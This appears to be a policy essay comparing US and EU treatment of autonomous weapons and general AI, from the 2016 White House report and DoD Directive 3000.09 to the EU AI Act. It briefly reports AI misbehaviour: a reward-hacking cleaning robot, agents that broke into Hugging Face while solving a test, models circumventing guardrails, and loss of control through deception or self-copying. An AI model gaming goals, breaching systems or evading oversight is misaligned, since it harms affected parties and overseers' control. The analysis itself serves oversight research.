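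Governance failure may not be among the most covered risks. One version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the model did not classify this category reliably enough to support that conclusion. This is probably because almost every law describes some kind of governance, which a model can misclassify as a discussion of how governance might fail.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the leading subjects may be those that already have legal or technical frameworks. Hagendorff gave much the same explanation for his guidelines, though he stressed technical fixes. The explanation fits security and privacy well but weapons less so, since armies have long had rules for testing and using weapons, yet the weapons subdomain is only in the middle of the list.

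### The counts for weapons and uncontrolled AI

The map shows its results in interactive charts. Hung and colleagues give exact counts for 684 US federal documents in the archive whose last major step, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table also includes security flaws, the most widely mentioned risk, for comparison.

| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Share of the 684 | Documents with good coverage |
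|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (or 160) | 16% (or 23%) | 48 (or 62) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |

The weapons row has two sets of figures because the paper's appendix swaps the definitions of the weapons and fraud subdomains. The taxonomy used to number these two subdomains in the opposite order, which may explain the error. The number of documents that mention weapons or cyberattacks is 112 if only the printed definitions are misplaced, and 160 if the model used them as printed.

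The higher figure may be unreliable. Only 20% of the documents listed under fraud mention finance and insurance, compared with 14% of all the federal documents. The gap would probably be larger if the listed documents were really about fraud. However, the fraud subdomain also covers impersonation and fake sexual imagery, which have little to do with finance or insurance.

Some results hold under either reading. More documents give good coverage to weapons and cyberattacks than to dangerous capabilities, and far more than to AI pursuing its own goals. About 40% of the documents that mention weapons or cyberattacks go into detail, compared with 33% for dangerous capabilities and 26% for AI pursuing its own goals. The 26% figure rests on ten documents, so a few mistakes by the model could change it a lot.

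The number of mentions is less clear. If 112 documents mention weapons and cyberattacks, that is slightly fewer than mention dangerous capabilities, but if 160 do, it is many more. The comparison also depends on what counts as a risk from general AI. Between 123 and 161 documents mention dangerous capabilities, AI pursuing its own goals or both, depending on how many mention both. That range is close to the two possible figures for weapons and cyberattacks, so the mentions don't show which group of risks gets more attention.

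Hung and colleagues also counted sectors and found that national security, which includes the armed forces and diplomacy, appears in 415 of the 684 documents, more than any other sector. Even if all 160 documents in the higher count for weapons were among them, 255 would mention national security without mentioning danger from weapons or cyberattacks. Much of what the US government writes about AI and security must therefore concern something else, such as buying AI, training staff to use it or competing with other countries. Counting mentions of the military would badly overstate how often laws treat military AI as a danger.

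### Experts and documents

The same research group surveyed 272 experts about the same 24 subdomains, in three rounds, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), dangerous capabilities and the weapons subdomain were among the five risks the experts thought most likely to lead to catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if companies and other organisations stay on their current course.

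The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion or some less tangible harm to civilization. A very expensive cyberattack would qualify even if it involved no autonomous weapon or out-of-control AI, so the experts' answers can't be used to rank the two dangers either. But they do show that people who study AI can consider a risk severe even when lawmakers seldom write about it. Nearly three times as many federal documents mention security flaws as mention dangerous capabilities, and the ratio is similar for weapons and cyberattacks on the lower count.

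### What exact counts would leave open

Correcting the appendix would not show how many documents discuss autonomous weapons. All the documents in the weapons subdomain could in principle be about malware. Some rules on autonomous weapons may also be in other subdomains. For example, a requirement to test whether a weapon can recognize its target would fit the subdomain on unreliable systems, which 261 documents mention. To get a count, someone would have to search the texts for autonomous weapons and read the matches.

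The figures also come mostly from American documents. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026), in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, a guide to a tool for browsing the group's data, warn that the governance documents may not represent the whole world. The UN talks on autonomous weapons would carry little weight in such a collection, however much they mattered to other governments. The collection also lacks any classified US rules on weapons.

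Many of the documents are proposals that never became law. CSET counted 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. The 684 federal documents cover ten more months and include executive orders and agency guidance, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that enacted laws are a minority. A bill with no support beyond its sponsor counts as much as a major executive order. The sample ends in January 2026, so none of these documents responds to the break-in at Hugging Face that July.

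The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to count documents as covering a risk when they only contain the language of governance. This error distorts small counts most. If the model wrongly counted 20 documents as mentioning each risk, the true count for AI pursuing its own goals would be 18 instead of 38, a fall of more than half, while the count for dangerous capabilities would fall by only about a sixth. The gap between weapons and AI pursuing its own goals could therefore be wider than it looks.

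A different choice of documents can also change the order. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores how well existing AI policy covers different risks. Of its eight categories, "Alignment & Control" has the highest average (1.04), followed by "Governance & Institutional" (0.85), "Security & Conflict" (0.73) and "Long-term / Existential" (0.67). This order differs from the federal counts, in which AI pursuing its own goals is far behind weapons, but the post covers prominent AI policies, whereas AGORA includes many narrow, little-known bills. Risks from general AI could also fall under both "Alignment & Control", which scores above "Security & Conflict", and "Long-term / Existential", which scores below it.

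## The United States: from the 2016 White House report to 2026

The US government's main policy texts are a better guide to whether it changed its mind about either danger than the counts of federal documents, which lump six years together. In 2016 officials advised that fears of superintelligent AI should barely affect policy, and they treated autonomous weapons as a question for the government to settle soon. By 2026 Congress had told the Department of Defense to prepare for general AI, and the department was planning a command for autonomous warfare. The department allowed autonomous weapons throughout, provided senior officials approved them.

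### The 2016 report

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) set out the Obama administration's view of AI. The White House science office held five public workshops on the subject and received 161 responses to a request for comments.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2016 White House report, called general AI a "notional future AI system". It described fears that AIs might design successively better AIs until machines were beyond human understanding or control and, at worst, humans went extinct. It advised that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

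The council's technology committee based part of its argument on timing, agreeing with what it took to be the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In the covering letter, John Holdren and Megan Smith, two senior White House technology officials, said machines were very unlikely to match people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years, or before about 2036.

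The report's own evidence is less reassuring. It cites a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents gave at least an even chance of human-level general AI by 2040. Someone who gives those odds would probably not call it very unlikely by 2036. The report warns that such predictions are highly uncertain and notes a long history of premature optimism about AI. But it also cites a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, and Holdren and Smith were forecasting 20 years ahead.

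The committee also made an argument that relied less on dates. It thought government policy in the near to medium term should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. In its view, the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

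One of the report's examples supports this. The report quotes a list of problems that AI researchers had posed for an imaginary cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for a room free of mess, the robot might disable its vision so that it never finds any. An engineer who learns to prevent that also learns something about more capable systems that pursue the wrong goal. The break-in at Hugging Face ten years later, when OpenAI's agents were trying to solve a test, was much the same kind of problem.

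However, the argument only covers precautions that are worth taking anyway. Others, such as a limit on how powerful a model developers may train, might be justified only if the fears could be right. The argument also depends on the government having time to change course once general AI looks close. The report partly addressed this by recommending that a council subcommittee track milestones in AI and report on them to senior officials, and that companies tell the government when a milestone was likely to be reached soon. One suggested milestone was a robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning. It would have been a poor warning sign by itself, since AI could become dangerously good at hacking long before a robot could clean a house.

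People who expected AI to have very large effects disagreed about the report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, was pleased that officials had acknowledged the debate and recommended research, and its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising". Hibbard's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) objected to a passage that likened AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard suspected that the officials knew this was an understatement and wrote it to avoid alarming the public.

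The 2016 White House report credited autonomy in weapons with greater precision and "more humane military operations", but acknowledged that moving away from direct human control carried risks and raised legal and ethical questions. It recommended that the government finish developing a single policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons for all its agencies, consistent with the laws of war.

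The report therefore put weapons ahead of general AI as a matter for policy. It came close to stating this ranking outright when it said that fears of superintelligence "should not be the main driver of public policy". It sought rules for using autonomous weapons lawfully but did not propose giving them up. In 2023 the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that there was still no government-wide policy on these weapons. The Department of Defense had its own rules, but they did not apply to the CIA, to the police or at the border.

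### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The department first issued its rules, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and revised them in January 2023. In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the original directive, describes this as its first major revision.

The central rule is the same in the 2012 and 2023 versions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department did not define "appropriate levels" in 2012 or, as the Arms Control Association noted, in 2023. The phrase does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander could arguably exercise enough judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

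Other rules are more specific. Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from its operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The 2023 version also incorporates the department's AI principles, which require that people be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

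Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the armed forces can field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. An approved weapon may have to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or mission change substantially.

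The exemptions matter as much as the approvals. These invented examples show how the directive would apply:

| Example | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| A drone that attacks only the target its operator has picked | Semi-autonomous, so exempt from the senior review |
| A ship's gun that shoots down a sudden wave of missiles while a sailor supervises | Exempt, as local defence against objects |
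| A missile that searches an area and attacks any tank it recognises | Senior approval before development and before fielding |
| A drone that finds and attacks enemy soldiers by itself | Senior approval before development and before fielding |
| A program that chooses and attacks computers by itself | Outside the directive, which excludes cyber capabilities |

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people, such as a drone that hunts soldiers. The US defence department's directive lets officials approve such a weapon, although the weapon can't use the exemption for local defence, which covers only attacks on objects. The directive is also an internal policy. The deputy secretary of defence approved the 2023 version, and the department could revise it without negotiating with any other country.

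Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the directive facilitates the continued development of autonomous weapons, as long as the department follows existing law and its own procedures and ethical principles. In 2016 the council had described it more neutrally, as neither prohibiting nor encouraging their development. Both descriptions are fair, because the directive gives developers a route to approval but lets officials refuse. How much it restrains development depends on how often they refuse, which can't be determined from the text.

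The directive's exclusion of cyber capabilities also matters for general AI, because it leaves out the kind of military AI most like the systems that have already acted in ways their developers did not intend. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were software attacking other software. If the department built a similar agent to use against an enemy's networks, the directive's rules on human judgment, testing and senior approval would not apply, though other rules might.

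The 2023 version was still current in early June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. On 5 June President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Newer rules may therefore have replaced some of those above.

The update could matter a great deal even if it changed only the definitions, because they determine which weapons need senior approval. Tan (2026) warned in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the department's push to put AI into weapons had exposed the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

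### How general AI reached official texts

The United States had a detailed policy on autonomous weapons years before it had one on general AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, also addressed these weapons directly in its 2021 final report. It opposed a global ban on them but wanted the United States to declare that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

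Loss of control entered federal policy through rules on the most powerful existing models. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of such models to report the results of safety tests to the government. The order listed a model's ability to evade human control by deception as one of the dangers. The 2016 committee had thought this danger too remote to affect policy, but it was now part of the reason for a requirement on developers. The order left military uses of AI to a separate memorandum, which Biden issued in 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25.

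Trump revoked the executive order when he returned to office in January 2025. Days later, he told senior officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House described "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and called for removing regulations that slowed companies down. The plan also supported research on controlling AI systems, but most of the government actions it proposed were meant to speed up AI.

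That December, Congress put general AI into defence law through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual bill that sets defence policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many meant to speed up adoption. Section 1535 required the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*.

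An earlier Senate bill had named it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The new name is vaguer, but the committee's duties still cover general AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project that tracks AI policy, says they include policies for governing advanced AI, adopting it and mitigating its risks, up to systems approaching general AI. According to Lawfare, the committee must also forecast how AI will develop and assess adversaries' progress.

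These duties cover general AI as both a possible danger and a possible acquisition, but they require much less than the rules on weapons do. An official can refuse to approve an autonomous weapon, whereas the committee's task is to study general AI and write policies for it. The duties don't restrict companies trying to build it. Based on the duties alone, weapons still ranked higher in 2025, although Congress clearly no longer considered general AI too remote for the Pentagon to plan for.

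Many of the same officials may end up judging both autonomous weapons and artificial general intelligence. The Senate version of the steering committee on artificial general intelligence made the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs a co-chair and included the under secretaries for research and acquisition, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial website on bills in Congress. All three also approve autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. If the final committee has a similar membership, it will be one of the few places where the same officials have formal duties on both dangers. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) also described a panel of senior defense leaders.

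### Two readings of the 2026 memorandum

Trump's order to update Directive 3000.09 was part of a broader memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum. NSPM-11 mentions neither general AI nor superintelligence. It calls for the updated directive to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", but sets no limit on what autonomous weapons may attack.

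But the memorandum does require that AI for national security be "steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It directs agencies to prioritize research on both. Developers would need these abilities to prevent a loss of control, so a document can require work on that danger without naming general AI, and a search for "AGI" or "superintelligence" would miss that requirement.

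The memorandum also says that no company or adversary should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models. Interference by a supplier is a very different problem from a model that nobody can switch off, and preventing that interference could remove one way of stopping a model. The memorandum leaves officials to resolve the conflict between protecting systems from their suppliers and keeping the ability to shut them down.

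Observers disagreed about its overall direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Klare saw a more cautious administration. He stressed the requirement for rigorous testing, the memorandum's ban on unlawful surveillance, and an executive order Trump had signed on 2 June.

Small Wars Journal's reading fits the memorandum better. The memorandum lists adoption first among its four main policies and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Testing was already required for autonomous weapons, although Klare presents the requirement as a departure from earlier guidance. In 2016, the council described rigorous testing as part of Directive 3000.09.

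The executive order is better evidence for Klare. It authorised the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and to set up a review of them before release, so that developers could fix flaws. Klare attributes the change partly to advanced models that had circumvented their guardrails, and partly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding flaws in computer code. Only the first reason concerns loss of control, because the fear about Mythos was mainly that people would use it to break into sensitive systems. Submitting a model for review was voluntary, whereas Biden's order had made reporting compulsory.

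### From permission to deadlines

Meanwhile, the department's plans for autonomous weapons grew more ambitious. In April 2026 it revised its doctrine on choosing military targets, without announcing the change. The new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. According to the doctrine, a human had initiated actions until then, but the speed of war and adversaries' advances might require "completely autonomous systems".

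The same doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human was always involved in critical operational decisions. This statement is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine's passage on autonomy was about the future. The new doctrine is therefore evidence of what planners expected to want, not of what American forces had already used.

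Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further on 30 September, when he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The department aims to have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027 and to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, according to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's mission, according to the memo, is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly and to keep adapting them. The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar command in its version of the next defence bill, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

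The command's name may make the change look larger than it is, because many of the drones it would bring together could be remotely piloted, and so not autonomous weapons. But the Army's plans for the same project include speeding up "autonomous fires", meaning artillery and similar weapons, to field them by fiscal 2028. The 2016 report had urged the government to finish a policy on autonomous weapons. Ten years later, the Pentagon's leaders were setting dates for acquiring autonomous systems and organising forces around them.

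### A greater danger or a greater prize?

The place of general AI in U.S. policy had changed just as much since 2016. The 2016 committee thought that concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on policy. In September 2026 the White House announced a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies, and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI with China. The accord's title is weak evidence of how the government ranked general AI against autonomous weapons, though, and the names of the accord and the dialogue don't show whether either also covered those weapons.

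The change may have come about because officials concluded that general AI was more dangerous than they had thought, or because they came to see it as a strategic asset that the United States had to obtain before its rivals. Either view could follow from expecting general AI sooner. The 2016 committee set it aside partly because it seemed decades away, and an official who expects it within a few years has more reason both to fear it and to want it.

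Biden's 2023 order fits the first explanation best, because it put a duty on American developers that a government interested only in winning a race would have had little reason to impose. The 2025 Action Plan fits the second, since it described AI as a race and treated regulation mainly as an obstacle. The committee Congress created fits both, because its work must cover how to reduce risks, how to adopt advanced AI and what adversaries are doing.

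A government would want AI to be controllable whether it saw AI as a danger or as an asset, since an army has no use for a weapon or a planning system that ignores orders. The 2026 memorandum's demand for controllable AI is therefore weak evidence of fear. A better test is whether the government would move more slowly to reduce the danger. By that test, the asset explanation fits the Trump administration's policies better, at least up to the summer of 2026. The administration replaced compulsory reporting with a voluntary review and ordered agencies to obtain the most advanced models quickly. The June executive order shows that worry about powerful models had some influence, but less than the wish to have them.

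The targeting doctrine justified more autonomy in weapons partly by what adversaries were doing. It acknowledged serious moral and legal problems and did not claim that the weapons had become less dangerous. In the 2026 memorandum, the White House likewise complained that competitors were deploying autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight, and promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over them. If competition can make officials want autonomous weapons more without changing their view of the risks, it can do the same for general AI.

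The steering committee's report, due in January 2027, should provide a more direct test of how officials view general AI. If the committee recommends delaying or forgoing some advanced systems until people can control them, that would suggest officials have revised their estimate of the danger. If it mostly recommends ways to acquire such systems sooner, that would support the view that officials want general AI mainly as an asset.

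## The European Union: from draft ethics guidelines to the AI Act

The European Union regulates products sold across its market, but its member states largely control their own armed forces, whereas in the United States one government could make rules for both autonomous weapons and general AI. This division helps explain why EU texts shifted their emphasis from autonomous weapons to general AI. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission, the EU's executive, supported a ban on autonomous weapons but could barely agree to mention general AI. By late 2026 EU law required developers of the most powerful AI models to assess and reduce the risks from those models, including loss of control, but it did not stop any member state from building or using an autonomous weapon.

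### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and asked the 52 members for voluntary ethics guidelines. Two members set out to define "red lines", uses of AI that nobody in Europe should pursue. They were Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* reports that the two ran workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

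A leaked early draft of the guidelines had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", according to the law firm Freshfields, which had taken part in the group's workshops. The section was a non-exhaustive list of uses that "should not happen on EU-territory".

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published for consultation on 18 December, no longer used the phrase. It instead had a section on "critical concerns raised by AI", which still included all four uses from Metzinger's list. But the members wrote that they "did not reach agreement on the extent" to which these uses raised concerns, and they asked the public for comments. They also warned that they might shorten the list later.

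Neither version would have been binding, but they gave different advice. The leaked draft said that work on weapons that pick their own targets should not happen in Europe. The published draft said that such work raised ethical problems but left open whether it should go ahead.

The published draft still took a fairly strong position on autonomous weapons. The members wrote that human beings "are, and must remain, responsible and accountable for all casualties". They warned of an uncontrollable arms race and of wars in which people had given up almost all control. They conceded that the weapons could reduce collateral damage, giving the odd example of "saving selectively children", but they supported a European Parliament resolution of 12 September 2018 that had called for an international ban.

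The group had therefore changed whom it was asking to act. With a red line, it would have asked companies and researchers to stay away from autonomous weapons immediately. By supporting the resolution, it asked governments to negotiate a treaty, which could take many years and might never happen, and asked very little of companies in the meantime.

The final guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019. The concerns had moved from the first chapter, on ethical principles, to the end of the document, after a long checklist for developers. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists them there together with examples of AI's benefits, such as its use against climate change. The passage on weapons survived the move almost intact, and the remark about collateral damage was gone. A journalist who saw the text in advance, Petitjean, in *"Prudent" guidelines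 on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, reported that the group backed a common EU position and a binding international instrument to ban the weapons. (Hagendorff nevertheless gave the EU guidelines no military mark.)

### General AI moves to a footnote

The group disagreed more about general AI. The published draft listed "potential longer-term concerns" in a separate subsection, which began with a second, stronger warning that the subsection had proved "highly controversial" among the members.

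The subsection gave three examples. Two of them, AI systems with conscious experience and AI systems that make moral judgments and act on them, have little to do with loss of control. The third was a general AI that improves itself repeatedly without supervision. A footnote explained that such a system could build a more powerful successor, which could build another, with no guarantee that its designers' goals would survive the redesigns. It might end up acting against human values even if the designers had been careful.

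The members who raised these concerns called them speculative and said that the probability might be "very low", but that the harm could in some cases be "very high". They wanted the EU to keep such risks in mind and fund research into them, and they wanted researchers in the field to follow safety conditions. Nobody proposed a ban. Even in the draft, the group supported new law on autonomous weapons but asked mainly for research on the risks of general AI.

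Public comments on the draft were as divided as the group. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's page *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, published an account of its work in her own name, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She calls general AI and artificial moral agents the most blatant example of conflicting comments. No subject caused more discussion within the group, and members were still debating it in the last hour of their last meeting before they adopted the guidelines. Most accepted that the EU should assess long-term risks, she writes, but they disagreed about whether general AI was one of them.

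The final text closely reflects that split. A short paragraph on longer-term concerns calls for regular assessments because the possible impact is high and the future uncertain. Only a footnote names any of these concerns, saying that some people consider general AI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence to be examples, while many others believe them to be unrealistic.

Klöver and Fanta report that the section on long-term risks "disappeared completely" apart from the footnote. This is true of general AI, which the main text no longer mentions, but it slightly overstates the change because the paragraph remained.

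These guidelines are better evidence of a ranking than most documents in this field, because the group's remit covered all of AI, including both dangers. The members ranked autonomous weapons well ahead of general AI, more because the threat was certain than because the harm would be greater. Countries and companies were already developing the weapons, whereas general AI did not exist and many of the members doubted it ever would. Even Metzinger, who wanted to keep the long-term section, thought its scenarios very unlikely, though he argued that the group shouldn't ignore them.

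### Who removed the red lines

Metzinger blames industry, and told Klöver and Fanta that the group's many industry representatives had pushed to delete the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from the whole document. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 of the 52 members as coming from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26, half the group, when lobby associations were included. Four members were experts in ethics, and ten came from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

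A second member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account. She said that industry members had played down the risks of AI, and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby group Digitaleurope, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the journalists.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was not on the group, helped Metzinger prepare some text for the guidelines near the end of the process. Häggström (2019) reports in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that none of it reached the final version. He does not say what the text was about or who rejected it, so his account confirms that Metzinger was overruled, but not that industry was responsible. He does share Metzinger's view that companies cultivate debates about ethics to delay regulation, which Metzinger calls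 "ethics washing".

In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject. In a longer passage quoted by Häggström, he wrote that the abstract principles were acceptable but that the substance on long-term risks and concrete applications had been "destroyed".

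Smuha comes closest to replying from the Commission's side, although she wrote in a personal capacity. Under its rules, the group adopted its documents by consensus, so in her view no group of stakeholders could impose its opinions on the rest. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead, but none did, including Metzinger. She also writes that members often did not divide along stakeholder lines on the most controversial points, including general AI.

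The consensus rule is a weaker defence than it looks, because a faction that would struggle to add something to a text can easily keep something out. If half the members disliked the idea of red lines, they could block them without persuading the other half. The signatures also prove little, because the first page of the guidelines says that members do not necessarily agree with every statement. Metzinger's op-ed suggests that he signed a document he thought flawed but better than nothing.

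On general AI, though, the evidence supports Smuha. Klöver and Fanta report that the two members who threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in were both academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi had recently been due to advise Google on an ethics board, but that is weak evidence that he was acting for industry, since many academics with no such link also considered general AI a distraction. Industry may also have wanted the section removed, but it did not need to push for that itself.

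The two disputes should therefore be treated separately. The claim that industry removed the red lines comes from two named participants, and nobody quoted in these accounts directly denies it. The leaked draft also fits their account, since it shows that the term was in the text and was removed before the public had commented. But neither Metzinger nor Pachl is reported as saying that companies objected specifically to the red line on weapons. The paragraph supporting a ban on autonomous weapons stayed in, so industry members were evidently willing to accept it. They may have cared more about facial recognition, which many more companies sell, or about the precedent of calling anything non-negotiable.

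Metzinger also told the journalists that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles, but the final text contradicts this. Smuha quotes its statement that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, "are absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". Under the guidelines, developers should not proceed with a system in its existing form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But the guidelines did not name any use of AI to which this applied, so a company could accept that dignity is absolute and still decide for itself that its weapon did not violate it.

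The charge of ethics washing looked stronger in April 2019 than a few months later. According to Smuha, the group's second report, in June, recommended that the EU explore binding rules for the critical concerns. The group also kept working on the checklist. The European Commission was preparing a law by July 2020, when the final version of the checklist came out, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page.

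### How the red lines fared in the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it in 2024. Binding rules now cover three of the four uses that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to rule out, but not the fourth, autonomous weapons.

| Subject | Final guidelines, April 2019 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people by AI | Critical concern | Restricts live facial recognition by police in public places |
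| AI in disguise | Critical concern | People must be told that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Citizen scoring | Critical concern | Prohibited when it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Autonomous weapons | Critical concern, with support for a ban | Outside the Act if the use is exclusively military |
| General AI | Named only in a footnote | No rules under that name, but duties for developers of the most powerful models |

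Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For example, a European company would have no duties under the Act for a drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself, if it sold the drone only to armies. If the company sold the same recognition software to a police force, the Act would apply to the police version.

The legislators explained the exclusion mainly by the limits of the EU's powers, since it can legislate only where its treaties allow. The AI Act rests mostly on the power to regulate the internal market, which lets the EU set common standards for products. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. Foreign and defence policy has its own procedure, in which governments normally decide unanimously and cannot pass ordinary legislation.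 The legislators added in the Act's preamble that international law was a more appropriate framework for AI used with lethal force.

Critics reply that the exclusion goes further than the treaties require. Civil-liberties groups, such as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, objected mostly to the exclusion for national security. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems for military purposes, but member states' governments widened the exclusion during negotiations. It now covers private companies as well as state agencies. The critics could also cite the EU's Court of Justice, which held in *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case on telephone and internet records, that a national security purpose does not by itself exempt a measure from EU law.

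This reply is convincing for surveillance but much less so for weapons. The 2020 case concerned duties that governments had placed on telecommunications companies, which EU law already regulated. It did not give the Union the power to decide how armies fight. Without an exclusion for national security, the AI Act might have restrained intelligence agencies, but it probably still would not have covered autonomous weapons.

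The exclusion is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous EU legislators considered these weapons. Whatever the reason for it, the exclusion means that a company can't be fined under the Act for helping an army select people to kill, although it can be fined for helping a city score its residents in a prohibited way.

### Duties for the most powerful models

The 2021 proposal also had no rules for general AI or for the models behind chatbots. Legislators added rules on "general-purpose AI models" during the negotiations, mainly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The term is easily confused with general AI but covers far more, because it includes models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as many existing models can.

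The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely, with serious effects on public health, safety or fundamental rights, for example. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold measures the computation used in training rather than how dangerous the model is, so the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and a developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

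A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Loss of control does not appear by name in that article, but the preamble, which helps courts interpret the Act, lists possible risks that include unintended problems of control over models that are not aligned with human intent, and models that copy themselves.

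The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more explicit. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
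- harmful manipulation

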